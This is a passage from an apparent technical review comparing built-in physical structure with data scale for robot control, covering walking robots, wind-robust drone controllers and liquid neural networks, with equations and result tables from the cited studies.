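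This is one of the clearest cases for structure in legged robots, because even a larger network can't use information about a collision that is no longer in its input. The form of the memory mattered less than having enough of it. A recurrent network, which updates a running summary at each moment, matched the two-second memory on slopes but not on steps.

Miki and colleagues tested a more specialised component, a gate that controls how much of the height map reaches the policy. The student combines the map and the robot's own readings into an estimate of its surroundings b, computed as

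b = g + α × m.

Here m contains features of the map, g is what the network infers from its recent history, and α is a set of numbers between 0 and 1. When these numbers are near 0, the policy relies on touch and memory, and when they are near 1, the map features reach the policy.

The gate seems to help the policy use good maps more than it protects the policy from bad ones. Across ten types of terrain, it reduced the average difference between the student's actions and the teacher's by about 12% when the map had small errors, but by only 4% when the errors were large. The team trained only one student of each design, so random seeds may explain some of the difference. Adding a recurrent memory also improved performance, and the versions without one failed to reconstruct the hidden quantities.

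Much of the protection against bad maps may come from varied training data. In 60% of cases, the student trained with a good map that had small errors. In 30%, large parts of the map were too high or too low, as in deep snow, and in 10% the map was almost pure noise. Miki and colleagues didn't train a student without these simulated faults, so how much the faults helped is unknown.

The choice of simulated terrain also matters. Lee and colleagues kept adjusting the terrain so that the teacher could cross it 50% to 90% of the time. A teacher trained on terrain chosen at random from the same ranges levelled off at a lower reward and succeeded less often in tests. Much of the random terrain was too hard, so the robot fell early and learned little from it. More training on random terrain would probably have closed the gap slowly.

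None of the three teams measured how success outdoors changed with the amount of simulated practice, the number of terrain types or the size of the network. Kumar and colleagues' walking policy practised for 1.2 billion steps, or about 139 days of walking, in one day on a desktop computer. It is still unknown whether ten times as much practice would make up for a shorter memory or a narrower range of terrain.

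### Giving the legs a rhythm

Lee's and Miki's policies also have structure in their actions. Each leg has a clock that runs through a cycle, and a fixed curve converts the time on the clock into a foot position. In Lee and colleagues' version, the foot rises by up to 20 cm and comes down again during half of the cycle, then stays down for the other half. If φ is the time on the clock and F is the curve, the target for the foot is

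target = F(φ) + r.

The policy outputs the correction r and how much to speed up or slow down the clock. At the basic rate of 1.25 cycles per second, a foot spends 0.4 seconds in the air and 0.4 on the ground. Even without the network's correction, a robot with sensible settings can step in place.

This lets the robot start learning from a stepping motion. It also makes some behaviours easier to learn than others, and the finished policy only trotted. The correction still leaves considerable freedom, and ANYmal showed a reflex that nobody had programmed. When it caught its foot on a 16.8 cm step, it raised the foot by up to 22.5 cm on the next swing, compared with about 13 cm on flat ground.

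Kumar and colleagues got a robot to walk outdoors without any clock or foot curve. Their policy chooses every joint's target angle directly, so a built-in rhythm isn't essential. But they put other assumptions into the reward, which penalised wasted effort and hard landings. They describe these penalties as critical for a realistic gait. In all three systems, a conventional feedback loop also moves the joints towards their targets.

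Comparing the A1 with ANYmal can't show how much the rhythm helps, because the robots, rewards and simulated terrain all differ. Measuring this would require training the same robot with and without the foot curve, with several different amounts of practice, which neither Lee's team nor Miki's did. With enough practice, the robot without the curve might do better on terrain that calls for unusual movements.

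A more recent design gets its movement patterns from data. In *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026), a transformer first learns a set of reusable skills and then learns when to use them on difficult ground. Using one policy and only onboard sensors, the robot crossed stairs, hurdles, gaps, stepping stones and fallen branches, and briefly reached 6 m/s when dropping from a height. This extends the earlier work to obstacles that need more than an adjusted trot. The designers still give the policy a starting set of movements but no longer write the foot's path by hand. The top speed doesn't show how often the robot would fall on ground unlike that in its training.

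### More bodies, but not more kinds of ground

The largest recent scaling experiment in this area varies the robot instead of the terrain. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) describes 1,012 simulated humanoids, quadrupeds and six-legged robots that differ in their proportions, knees and joint limits. The researchers kept 20% of them for testing and trained policies on between 5% and 100% of the rest.

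In this version of the teacher–student method, each body had its own expert, and one student learned to imitate all the experts from 2 billion recorded moments. Training the experts took about five days on 160 graphics processors and more than 2 trillion simulated steps. Each body therefore got about 2 billion steps, not far from the 1.2 billion that Kumar and colleagues used for the A1, so most of the added scale came from training on more bodies.

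Training the student on all of the training bodies instead of 5% of them could double its total reward on unfamiliar bodies of the same class. Quadrupeds and six-legged robots stopped improving at about 100 bodies, while humanoids continued to improve. Adding bodies also worked better than collecting more data from a small, fixed set, which fits the earlier finding about robot arms that variety can matter more than volume. The student also has built-in structure, since it uses a supplied description of each joint to interpret that joint's readings.

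These curves measure success with new bodies and don't show how performance changes on ground outside the training range. The final policy controlled a real Unitree Go2 quadruped on grass, cobblestones and gravel, even after the team reduced one knee's range of motion by 20%. It also controlled a Unitree H1 humanoid in a laboratory. Without the same outdoor tests for policies trained on fewer bodies, these demonstrations can't show that scale was the reason for the success.

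Humanoid controllers that learn to imitate large collections of human movement raise the same issue. Recordings made on a studio floor contain no examples of walking through mud. If researchers test only whether the robot can copy movements missing from its training, a rising score is no evidence that it will handle unfamiliar ground. To test whether scale helps with terrain, they would have to keep some levels of friction, softness or step height out of training.

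### Using depth only during training

A teacher can also supply information about the shape of outdoor scenes. Khan (2026) applied this idea to video from farm robots made by Aigen in *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations*. The system is a world model, a network that predicts what the robot will observe after a particular action. It turns each image into a list of 192 numbers and predicts the next list rather than every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the texture of leaves.

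During training, the same network also processes a depth image of the same scene. An added penalty encourages the two lists of numbers to point in similar directions:

penalty = 1 − cos θ,

where θ is the angle between them. The penalty is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The bias is soft, since the penalty competes with the other training goals. In use, the model needs only a colour camera.

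Khan trained a model on about 31,000 frames from one type of robot, then tested it on new farm footage and on TartanGround, a simulated benchmark with a different robot and surroundings. Similarity in the table measures how closely the model's prediction matches what the robot observed 10 or 20 steps later, so higher is better.

| Measure | Without depth | With depth |
|---|---|---|
| Error in estimating the robot's own motion | 0.0022 | 0.0015 |
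| Similarity after 10 steps, farm | 0.903 | 0.890 |
| Similarity after 10 steps, TartanGround | 0.716 | 0.745 |
| Similarity after 20 steps, TartanGround | 0.458 | 0.537 |

The version with depth predicted slightly worse on the farm but better in the unfamiliar setting, where its advantage grew as predictions got longer. It also reacted more strongly to sudden changes in brightness, which have little to do with shape. Khan suggests that knowing the layout of a scene helps the model detect implausible lighting, but concedes that any suitable extra training goal might have had a similar effect.

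The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because only the version with depth had extra parameters during training, which Khan merged into the ordinary network afterwards. The results come from one representative run of each version. DINOv2, a general image network pretrained without this depth penalty, scored 0.533 on the 20-step test, almost the same as the version with depth. It did worse on most of the other measures, and Khan warns that this kind of similarity score can favour models whose numbers change slowly.

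No robot used the model to choose its movements, so the study doesn't show that depth training prevents falls or wrong turns. Depth also carries no direct information about friction or softness. A legged robot would still have to sense those by touch, even if a similar penalty helped it recognise the shape of new ground.

### How failures show

A wrong height map can make a robot step too high, too low or in the wrong place. In Miki and colleagues' tests, a reflective metal floor appeared as a trench, low branches as tall obstacles, and snow left parts of the map empty. Slipping feet also made the robot's estimate of its own position less accurate, which shifted the whole map. The robot usually recovered after its feet touched the ground. When it stepped on a foam block that looked solid, for example, it lowered its estimate of the height and kept the correction after lifting its foot. With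 its sensors covered, it bumped into the first stair and then climbed it.

Correction by touch works only if the first contact is safe. At the edge of a cliff, the robot can't see the ground below, so the map has no data there and the policy acts as if the surface continues. Miki and colleagues warn that the robot may step off and fall. Training on more simulated cliffs might make it more cautious around gaps in the map, but a robot that always treats missing data as a cliff would also stop in front of snow, which can leave similar gaps. Miki's team suggests having the policy estimate its own uncertainty and probe doubtful ground with a foot.

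An overly cautious robot stays upright but makes little progress. Hesitation is sometimes reasonable, as when Miki's robot slowed down in front of steps above 32 cm, which were close to its physical limit. A better sign of too much randomization is slow walking on firm, dry ground that a policy trained on a narrower range of conditions crosses easily. If a version given the true friction values walks faster there, the robot needs better estimates of the ground, not just a narrower training range.

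Errors in the simulator can also cause failures on terrain that the training seemed to cover. Miki and colleagues first modelled stairs as a grid of heights, which made the vertical faces slope slightly. The policy learned to use those slopes, then did poorly on real stairs. The team fixed this by building the simulated stairs from boxes. More training on the sloped stairs would only have reinforced the policy's reliance on the slopes.

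## Handling wind, payload and worn hardware

A drone in a gust has much the same problem as a legged robot on ice, because its usual commands no longer produce the usual motion. But engineers can write down the physics of a flying drone far more completely than the physics of mud. They can put those equations into a learned controller in three ways:

- A residual model predicts the motion from known equations, and a network learns only the remaining error.
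- An energy-based network learns the system's energy, and the equations of mechanics convert that energy into motion.
- Model predictive control (MPC) plans a short sequence of commands with a physical model, carries out the first, then plans again. Placed inside a policy, it computes the commands while a network decides what they should achieve.

### Learning only what the equations miss

For a drone that flies straight up or down, the residual model is

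m a = T − m g + f,

where m is the mass, a the upward acceleration, T the commanded thrust, g the strength of gravity and f the residual force, which covers everything the model omits. An engineer can work out f from a flight recording, because the other quantities are known or measurable. A network then learns to predict f, and the controller adjusts its thrust to cancel it.

Suppose a 2 kg drone commands 30 newtons of thrust. With g rounded to 10, the model predicts an acceleration of 5 m/s². If the drone measures 2 m/s², the residual is 2 × (2 − 5) = −6 newtons. The next table shows three different causes that fit this measurement, with accelerations in m/s².

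| Condition | 30 N commanded | 40 N commanded |
|---|---|---|
| As modelled | 5 | 10 |
| Steady downdraught of 6 N | 2 | 7 |
| Payload of 0.5 kg | 2 | 6 |
| Worn motors that deliver 80% of the thrust | 2 | 6 |

A second measurement at 40 newtons distinguishes the wind from the payload and the worn motors. No vertical thrust command can distinguish the payload from the worn motors, but 25% more thrust corrects for both. As with RMA's walking robot, the controller can correct for the effect without identifying the cause. If only one motor were worn, the drone would also tilt, which would reveal the cause.

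### How Neural-Fly adapts to wind

A residual network trained in one wind will be wrong in another. An influential answer came in 2022 from the California Institute of Technology. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, split the residual into a part that all winds share and a part that depends on the wind:

f(x, w) ≈ φ(x) a(w).

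Here x describes the drone's motion and w describes the wind. The network φ outputs a set of features, which are force patterns that depend on the drone's motion. The 12 coefficients in a determine how much of each pattern the current wind produces. The drone can adapt quickly because only these coefficients change during flight.

To collect training data, the team flew a 2.6 kg drone along random paths for two minutes in each of six steady winds, from still air to 6.1 m/s. These 12 minutes gave 36,000 data points, and training took five minutes on a desktop computer. It repeated the following steps:

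1. Draw two batches of data from the same wind.
2. On the first batch, find the coefficients that best fit the measured forces.
3. On the second, adjust φ to reduce the error that remains with those coefficients.
4. Have a second network guess the wind from φ's output, and penalise φ when the guess is right.

The last step keeps φ from learning to identify each training wind by the drone's tilt, which it could do because a drone leans into the wind. If φ did this, it would fit the six recorded winds well, but its features would be of little use in other winds.

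In flight, the controller updates its estimate â of the coefficients 50 times a second. With a single coefficient, the rule is

dâ/dt = −λâ + (Pφ/R)(y − φâ) + Pφs.

The first term makes old estimates fade. The second corrects the predicted force φâ towards the measured force y, and the third responds to s, which combines the drone's position and velocity errors. P sets how fast the estimates adapt, and R reflects how noisy the force measurements are.

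Combining a learning rule with a feedback controller can make a drone unstable, because each reacts to the other's mistakes. The third term prevents this. Let e be the error in the coefficient, and consider the quantity

V = ½ m s² + e²/(2P),

which is zero only when the drone is on course and the coefficient is right. A wrong coefficient produces an unwanted force −φe, which changes V at the rate −φes. The third term changes e at the rate Pφs, which changes V at the rate +φes, so the two effects cancel. What remains is the ordinary feedback and the correction of the force estimate, both of which shrink V, plus disturbances from noise and imperfect features.

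O'Connell and colleagues prove that the position error therefore shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than the highest value over time of

C₁|d| + C₂|ε| + C₃(λ|a| + |da/dt|).

In this bound, d is the force that the features can't represent, ε is the measurement noise, and C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants. The last term grows with the strength of the wind and with how fast it changes. The bound also covers winds outside the training range, but nobody knows d for those winds until a drone has flown in them. The theorem guarantees that the error stays bounded, but it doesn't give the limit in centimetres. It assumes that the motors can supply whatever force the controller commands.

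The tests therefore matter as much as the theorem. The team flew a figure-of-eight in a wind tunnel built from 1,296 fans. The table shows the average distance from the intended path over six laps, in centimetres. The last three columns include winds stronger than any in training.

| Controller | Still air | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1–10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional feedback | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
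| L1 adaptive control | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly with constant features | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly with another drone's features | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

L1 adaptive control and INDI (incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion) estimate the residual force directly from recent motion, without learned features. Neural-Fly beat both in every wind, but its lead over the best controller without learned features shrank from 31% in still air to 14% at 12.1 m/s, twice the strongest training wind. The version with constant features adapts by the same rule, so comparing it with Neural-Fly shows what the learning contributed. Learned features lowered the error by 42% in still air and 22% in the strongest test wind.

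The benefit was again large in the varying wind, at 43%. Controllers that estimate the force directly always lag slightly behind it. Neural-Fly uses its features to predict how the force will change as the drone turns, so it lags less.

The features learned on the other drone, which weighs only 1.4 kg, worked almost as well, so they evidently capture something about airflow that isn't specific to one machine. Outdoors, with satellite positioning and winds up to about 17 km/h, the average error was 7.5 cm. The experiment shows how little data a structured model needs, but it doesn't show what scale would achieve because it didn't include a large end-to-end policy trained in many winds.

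### Networks that learn an energy

Energy-based networks build in a more general law. Instead of predicting motion directly, a Hamiltonian network outputs a single number H, the energy of a system with position q and momentum p. Hamilton's equations then give the motion:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

The slopes of the energy function H determine the motion. For a ball on a hill, the first equation makes velocity equal momentum divided by mass, and the second makes the ball accelerate downhill. Substituting both equations into the rate of change of H gives zero, so the network's predictions conserve its learned energy whatever the training data contain. Lagrangian networks start from kinetic energy minus potential energy but otherwise have the same structure.

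Real robots gain energy from motors and lose it to friction. Engineers add both to the second equation:

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q − Dv + Gu,

where v is the velocity, D the damping, u the motor command and G a factor that converts commands into forces. The energy then changes at the rate −Dv² + Guv, so friction can only remove it. *Port-Hamiltonian Neural ODE Networks on Lie Groups For Robot Dynamics Learning* (2024) uses a separate network for the losses, including air drag, and applies the design to a simulated pendulum and to simulated and real quadrotors (drones with four rotors).

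Leaving out the damping can be a serious mistake. Suppose a swinging arm loses 15% of its energy on each swing. After ten swings it has 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, of the energy it started with. A model that strictly conserves energy predicts that the arm will still swing as high as it did at the start. Training on more recordings won't correct this, because no energy function can make the arm slow down permanently. An incorrect symmetry imposes the same kind of minimum error.

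### What made Hamiltonian networks accurate

Hamiltonian networks often predict simple mechanical systems much better than ordinary networks do, and researchers usually credited energy conservation. *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) tests that explanation by separating the assumptions these networks combine. The ordinary networks it uses for comparison also predict rates of change, so both kinds of model compute motion in the same way. Both predicted the motion of simulated pendulums, some with rigid links and some with springs, for 20 times the length of the training sequences.

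Energy conservation explained very little. Among models that predicted the motion equally well, the Hamiltonian ones conserved the true energy no better than the ordinary ones. A Hamiltonian network conserves its learned energy perfectly, but the learned energy drifts away from the true energy because training fits the slopes of the energy function, and small errors in slope add up. An error of 0.01 joules per centimetre becomes one joule over a metre.

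The team also trained ordinary networks with a penalty for breaking the mathematical structure of Hamilton's equations. A stronger penalty made the motion more Hamiltonian but did not meaningfully improve long predictions.

Most of the gain came from a simpler assumption, called second-order structure:

dq/dt = v and dv/dt = A(q, v).

An ordinary network can predict a position that moves one way while the velocity points another. Building in the rule that position changes at the rate given by velocity prevents this and leaves the network only the acceleration to learn. With this rule, ordinary networks matched Hamiltonian networks on many of the systems Gruver and colleagues tested.

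The rest of the gap depended on the choice of coordinates. For a chain of rigid links described by joint angles, the formula for energy is fairly short but the one for acceleration is long, so the energy is easier to learn. For spring pendulums in x–y coordinates, the two formulas are about equally complicated, and the Hamiltonian advantage disappeared.

With drag added, the second-order network did about as well as a Hamiltonian network with extra terms for control and damping, and used a fraction of the parameters. The team then tested the networks on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where motors add energy and bodies touch the ground. The Hamiltonian networks did worse than ordinary networks on every one of these systems, because they had trouble fitting even the training data. Ordinary networks with second-order structure did best.

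Even this weaker assumption doesn't always help. In a later check on three more systems, the plain network slightly outperformed both structured ones on two. All these experiments measure prediction error, not how well a robot flies with a new load. They are still a reason for caution about claims that physics improved a model, because the improvement may come from the most ordinary of several physical assumptions, and the others may cause problems on a real robot.

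### An optimizer inside the policy

Predictive control uses physics each time it chooses a command. In drone racing, its weakness is the cost function, the formula that scores each possible plan. The goal is to pass gates quickly, which is hard to express as a smooth formula, so engineers usually compute a path in advance and have the controller follow it.

Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues (2023), in *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, let a network write the cost function during the flight. If zₖ is one component of the drone's state or command k steps ahead, its contribution to the cost is

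Qₖ zₖ² + pₖ zₖ.

With Q = 1 and p = −4, the cost is lowest at z = 2. With Q = 10 and p = −40, the best value is still 2, but missing it by the same amount raises the cost ten times as much. The network therefore sets both the targets and their importance, and the optimizer finds commands that obey the drone's equations of motion and stay within its motors' limits. The whole system can learn by trial and error because the designers can calculate how a change in Q or p would change the command.

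They compared it with a plain network trained in the same conditions and with ordinary MPC following a precomputed path. Starting positions varied over a cube three metres wide in the tests, compared with one metre in training. In the last test, a simulated gust pushed the drone with a force of 1.5 times its weight during part of a vertical flight. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Controller | Horizontal track | Vertical track | Vertical track with gust |
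|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 74.8 | 53.6 | 6.5 |
| Ordinary MPC | 64.9 | 72.3 | 0.0 |
| Network with MPC inside | 90.4 | 64.5 | 83.3 |

Ordinary MPC also had a model of the drone but never succeeded in the gust test, so having a model can't by itself explain the combined policy's result. Ordinary MPC follows a fixed path, which is of little use once the gust has pushed the drone away from it. The combined policy can choose new targets from wherever the drone ends up and compute suitable commands for them. Ordinary MPC did best on the vertical track without wind, but mainly because it descended at less than half the speed.

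Romero and colleagues also changed the drone itself after training. They increased its mass by up to 27% and changed its resistance to turning by up to 80% and its maximum turning rate by up to 40%. The last change resembles one effect of worn hardware. The combined policy succeeded more often than the plain network as these values moved further from those used in training.

None of the learned policies were trained with wind, so the comparison doesn't show that a plain network needs an optimizer to handle gusts. Domain randomization might have been enough. The plain network also trained for only 21 minutes, while the combined one trained for eleven and a half hours. A fairer test would train the plain network for equally long, with varied winds and masses.

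On a real racing drone with no added disturbance, the two policies performed almost equally well. They took 5.39 and 5.40 seconds per lap and succeeded in 85.7% and 87.5% of runs, probably 6 of 7 and 7 of 8. The policy with the optimizer needs 13.5 milliseconds per command, compared with 0.5 for the other, and someone has to supply its equations of motion in advance.

### Using physics only during training

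Physics can also help train a policy that contains no physical model when it flies. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a simulator scores each attempt but does not calculate how a different command would have changed the result. A differentiable simulator calculates both. If a drone accelerates sideways at a for t seconds, it moves ½at², so each extra 1 m/s² moves it half a metre further in one second. If the drone passes 20 cm too close to a branch after one second, it needed 0.4 m/s² more, and the training algorithm can calculate this from a single attempt.

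In *Back to Newton's Laws*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained drones this way to fly through forests and city parks. The work later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Their simulator treats the drone as a single point with thrust, air drag and a short control delay. The training score combines speed, distance from obstacles and smoothness.

Calculating the learning signal through the whole ten-second flight didn't work well at first. An early command affects every later position, so distant obstacles that the camera couldn't yet see dominated the signal. The team fixed this by multiplying the influence of an event t seconds later by e^(−0.92t), which reduces the influence of an obstacle three seconds away to about 6% of its original value.

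The resulting policy succeeded in 90% of simulated flights through complex surroundings, compared with 60% for the previous best system. In a real forest, it reached 20 m/s, twice the earlier record for a learned policy. It runs on a $21 computer. The comparison with the previous system doesn't isolate the effect of the physics, because that system learned by imitating an expert planner. A comparison with PPO, the trial-and-error algorithm used for the walking robots, comes closer to isolating it. Zhang and colleagues reached PPO's best reward with 10% as many simulated samples.

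This supports the savings claim, at least for training in a simulator. It is weaker evidence about changed dynamics, because the tests varied the obstacles and speed rather than the wind or load. More information also did not always help. Policies given sharper depth images did better in training but worse in tests, probably because they had learned details that real, noisy depth cameras don't reproduce.

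### Adapting more than a few coefficients

Neural-Fly leaves most of the controller fixed. Later systems use faster computers and simulators to change more of it during flight.

In *Learning on the Fly*, Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025) retrain a drone's policy while the drone flies. One process trains a residual model on the difference between measured and predicted acceleration, and a second retrains the policy in a differentiable simulator that includes this difference. They deliberately overfit the policy to the current wind or payload, and it adapts within about five seconds of training.

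In hovering tests with a large disturbance, the average error was 1.23 m without adaptation, 0.55 m for MPC with L1 adaptive control, and 0.23 m for DATT, a policy trained in advance on randomized conditions. Pan and colleagues reduced it to 0.11 m with online learning. With a small disturbance, their error was 0.8 cm, almost the same as DATT's 0.9 cm. Training on varied conditions was enough for disturbances within the training range, and online learning helped when they went well beyond it.

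*Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (Altawaitan and Atanasov, 2026) replaces the written equations inside MPC with a network and updates that network in flight. Updating every weight would be too slow for the drone's own processor, so the method adjusts only a small grid of numbers in each layer, along the directions that mattered most in the original training. The method keeps some built-in structure. The network predicts changes in the drone's state and doesn't receive its position, because the laws of motion are the same everywhere. A real drone used this method to follow a path while carrying a payload equal to 35% of its weight. The paper also names motor wear as a reason to adapt, though a payload is easier to set up in an experiment.

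*RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) is the best argument for training on varied robots rather than building in explicit physics. The team trained a teacher policy for each of 1,000 different simulated quadrotors, then taught one network with memory to imitate all the teachers. The network contains no equations of motion, and its weights don't change in flight. Its memory lets it adjust within milliseconds to a quadrotor it has never controlled. The team also tested it in wind, with different propellers, and while someone poked the drone.

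Another learned controller, in *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), flew a 39-gram drone whose thrust-to-weight ratio was outside the training range. Its average tracking error rose by only 1.6 cm in gusts of up to 2.5 m/s and by 1.1 cm with a 5-gram weight swinging below it. Those gusts are mild next to Neural-Fly's 12.1 m/s, and a 39-gram drone and a 2.6 kg one respond to wind very differently, so the two results don't show which method is better. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) takes a middle course by using a learned estimator to infer the wind from the drone's existing motion and control signals and pass the estimate to the policy. So far it has been tested only in simulated turbulence.

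These policies still depend on physics equations, because simulators produced their training data. Engineers often choose between keeping the equations in the finished controller and using them beforehand to generate varied enough training data. Keeping them in the controller makes more sense when real flight data are scarce or when conditions may go beyond what the simulator covered.

### Checking whether the assumed physics holds

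An engineer can test the equations before training anything. In a simple version of this test, Zhang and colleagues replayed the commands from a real flight in their simulator, compared the simulated speed with satellite measurements, and chose the drag values that gave the closest match. Above 9 m/s, drag decelerated their small drone at more than 5 m/s², about half the acceleration due to gravity. A model without drag might have looked adequate in slow flight but would have failed this test. The recorded run should therefore include the fastest and most heavily loaded conditions the robot will meet.

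If the replay doesn't match, the pattern of the residual force helps identify the missing physics. A residual that doesn't change with thrust suggests steady wind. One that grows in proportion to thrust suggests a payload or weak motors, as in the 2 kg drone above, and one that grows with speed suggests drag. If the same command in the same state produces different residuals, something unmeasured is changing, so the controller needs memory or online adaptation.

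An engineer needs to check energy separately before using a network that conserves it. The engineer calculates the change in the robot's total kinetic and potential energy between two moments, then subtracts the work done by the motors. If the result is negative by more than the measurement error, the model needs a damping term. If it is positive, the estimate of motor force is probably wrong, or something outside the robot, such as wind, is pushing it.

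Given Gruver's results, a fair test of an energy-based network should also compare it with an ordinary network whose only built-in physics is that velocity changes position. Both should train on the lighter winds and loads, with several training runs each, and be tested on the heaviest. If the simpler network does as well on that test, the extra equations aren't contributing to robustness.

Finally, the robot must be strong enough to make the correction. Neural-Fly's drone can produce thrust equal to 2.2 times its weight. Because some of that thrust must hold the drone up, it can resist a steady sideways force of at most √(2.2² − 1), or about 1.96, times its weight. Worn motors that deliver 60% of their thrust would lower that limit to about 0.86 times its weight. If the force exceeds the limit, the drone drifts away however accurately the controller has estimated the wind.

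## Handling weather, season and degraded sensors

Fog changes the light that reaches a robot's sensors, but it doesn't move the objects around the robot or change how its motors respond. A robot with all the necessary skills may therefore be unable to see what it needs. Engineers can write down much of the physics, as they can for the drag on a drone, and use it to correct sensor readings, choose sensors with different weaknesses, or generate training data.

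### What weather does to each signal

In fog, a camera loses contrast with distance. If J is an object's brightness in clear air, A the brightness of the fog and d the distance, the camera records

I = tJ + (1 − t)A, with t = e^(−βd),

where β measures how dense the fog is. A value of 0.03 per metre limits visibility to about 100 m. At 50 m, t is then 0.22, so a dark car in front of a pale wall has 22% of its usual contrast.

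Lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, loses more signal because each pulse crosses the fog twice. The echo from 50 m away falls to 0.22², or about 5%, of its usual strength. The droplets also send back echoes, which can look like an object.

Car radar uses waves about 4 mm long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, so they pass through fog with little loss. But radar shows much less detail than a camera or lidar. The table also gives typical effects of other conditions.

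| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Distant objects fade | Weak echoes, false echoes from droplets | Little change |
| Rain | Drops on the lens distort the image | Wet roads reflect pulses away from the sensor | Some loss in heavy rain |
| Falling snow | Flakes hide parts of the scene | Flakes appear as scattered points | Little change until wet snow covers the sensor |
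| Low sun | Bright areas turn pure white | More background noise | No change |
| Winter | Snow hides road markings, trees are bare | Snowbanks change the shape of the roadside | Snowbanks may add echoes |

An engineer who knows t and A can solve the fog equation for J, but dividing by t magnifies the camera's noise about 4.5 times at 50 m and 20 times at 100 m. Glare is worse, because a pixel at its maximum value gives the same reading whether the light was slightly too bright or a hundred times too bright, so no formula can recover the actual brightness.

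Seasonal change is a different problem from sensor degradation, since a camera pointed at a snow-covered road records it correctly. The snow hides the lane, and better optics can't reveal it. To find the lane, the robot's policy must have learned to use cues that remain visible in winter, such as the line of trees beside the road.

### A neuron that changes its own speed

Liquid neural networks are the best-known attempt to make a small, structured network robust to changes in scenery. Their structure lies in how each artificial neuron changes over time, rather than in the optics described above. Hasani's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (2020), introduced them, drawing on the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons.

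For a single neuron, the equation in Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, becomes

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)x + fA.

Here x is the neuron's state, τ and A are constants, and f is a positive number that depends on the current input and the state of the network. The state moves towards fA/(1/τ + f), and the neuron's time constant, which measures how long it takes to respond, is 1/(1/τ + f).

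Suppose τ is 1 second and A is 1. If a weak input makes f equal to 0.25, the neuron's state moves towards 0.2 with a time constant of 0.8 seconds. If a strong input makes f equal to 4, the state moves towards 0.8 with a time constant of 0.2 seconds. In a simpler model with a fixed time constant, the input would change only the target. The liquid neuron's state also stays between 0 and A if it starts there, so a burst of noise can't push it outside that range.

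Solving this equation step by step is slow. A faster version, the closed-form continuous-time network (CfC), computes the state directly as

x = s g + (1 − s)h,

where g and h are outputs of small networks and s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input and the elapsed time.

This resembles the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a 1997 design that also uses the input to control how quickly its memory fades, though the control takes a different form. In *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, Farsang and Grosu (2026) treat the liquid time constant in their own networks as a forget gate, the LSTM's term for this control.

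Chahine and colleagues give a stronger reason to expect robustness, citing a proof that liquid networks are dynamic causal models, which represent how outside interventions and internal states affect each other. However, the proof requires only that f increases with its input, stays bounded and never changes too steeply. Those conditions concern the shape of f, not what the network has learned, so a network can meet them and still associate the target with the trees behind it. The earlier theorem about robust agents derives a causal model from demonstrated adaptation, rather than the reverse.

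### The car with 19 control neurons

In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues trained a network to steer a car from camera images. A convolutional network reduced each image to 32 features. A neural circuit policy (NCP), made of 19 liquid neurons with 253 connections, then converted those features into a steering command. The NCP's sparse wiring follows patterns in a worm's nervous system.

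The well-known figure of 19 neurons does not include the convolutional network. Yuan (2020), in the AI news site Synced, reports that the complete system was 63 times smaller than the best purely convolutional one. The control part alone was 970 times sparser than an LSTM and 241 times sparser than a continuous-time recurrent network.

The LSTM was best at predicting the human driver's steering on recordings, but it failed to drive properly when the team disturbed its camera images, while the liquid controller was more robust. As in the robot-arm experiments on scaling, accuracy on recorded actions poorly predicted performance on the real machine.

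The disturbance was random noise, which is a limited substitute for weather. A convolutional filter partly cancels random noise by averaging over neighbouring pixels. Averaging doesn't remove fog, because fog dims neighbouring pixels together and distant objects more than near ones.

MIT's *These neural networks know what they're doing* reports that the controller attended to the horizon and the edges of the road, as a human driver should. This makes its robustness more plausible, since those features remain visible through many changes in weather. But snow can hide the edges of a road and fog can hide the horizon, so attending to them in good weather does not guarantee that the controller will attend to the right features in bad weather.

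### Flying from the woods to the city

Chahine and colleagues tested liquid networks on real changes in scenery. A human pilot flew a drone towards five targets in a wood, and the networks learned to imitate the flights using only the drone's camera. The training procedure also varied the images' brightness, contrast and colour saturation, and repeatedly cropped still images to simulate flying towards a target.

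In the main test, the drone started about 10 m from a red camping chair. It had to get within 2 m and keep the chair in the centre of the image for ten seconds. Each network made 40 flights in each place. The patio also had other chairs, some of them red. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Network | Training woods | Nearby woods | City lawn | City patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 82.5 | 92.5 | 62.5 | 27.5 |
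| GRU-ODE | 50.0 | 17.5 | 32.5 | 17.5 |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5 | 82.5 | 17.5 | 25.0 |
| Temporal convolution | 7.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Liquid, NCP | 100.0 | 95.0 | 57.5 | 52.5 |
| Liquid, CfC | 85.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 67.5 |

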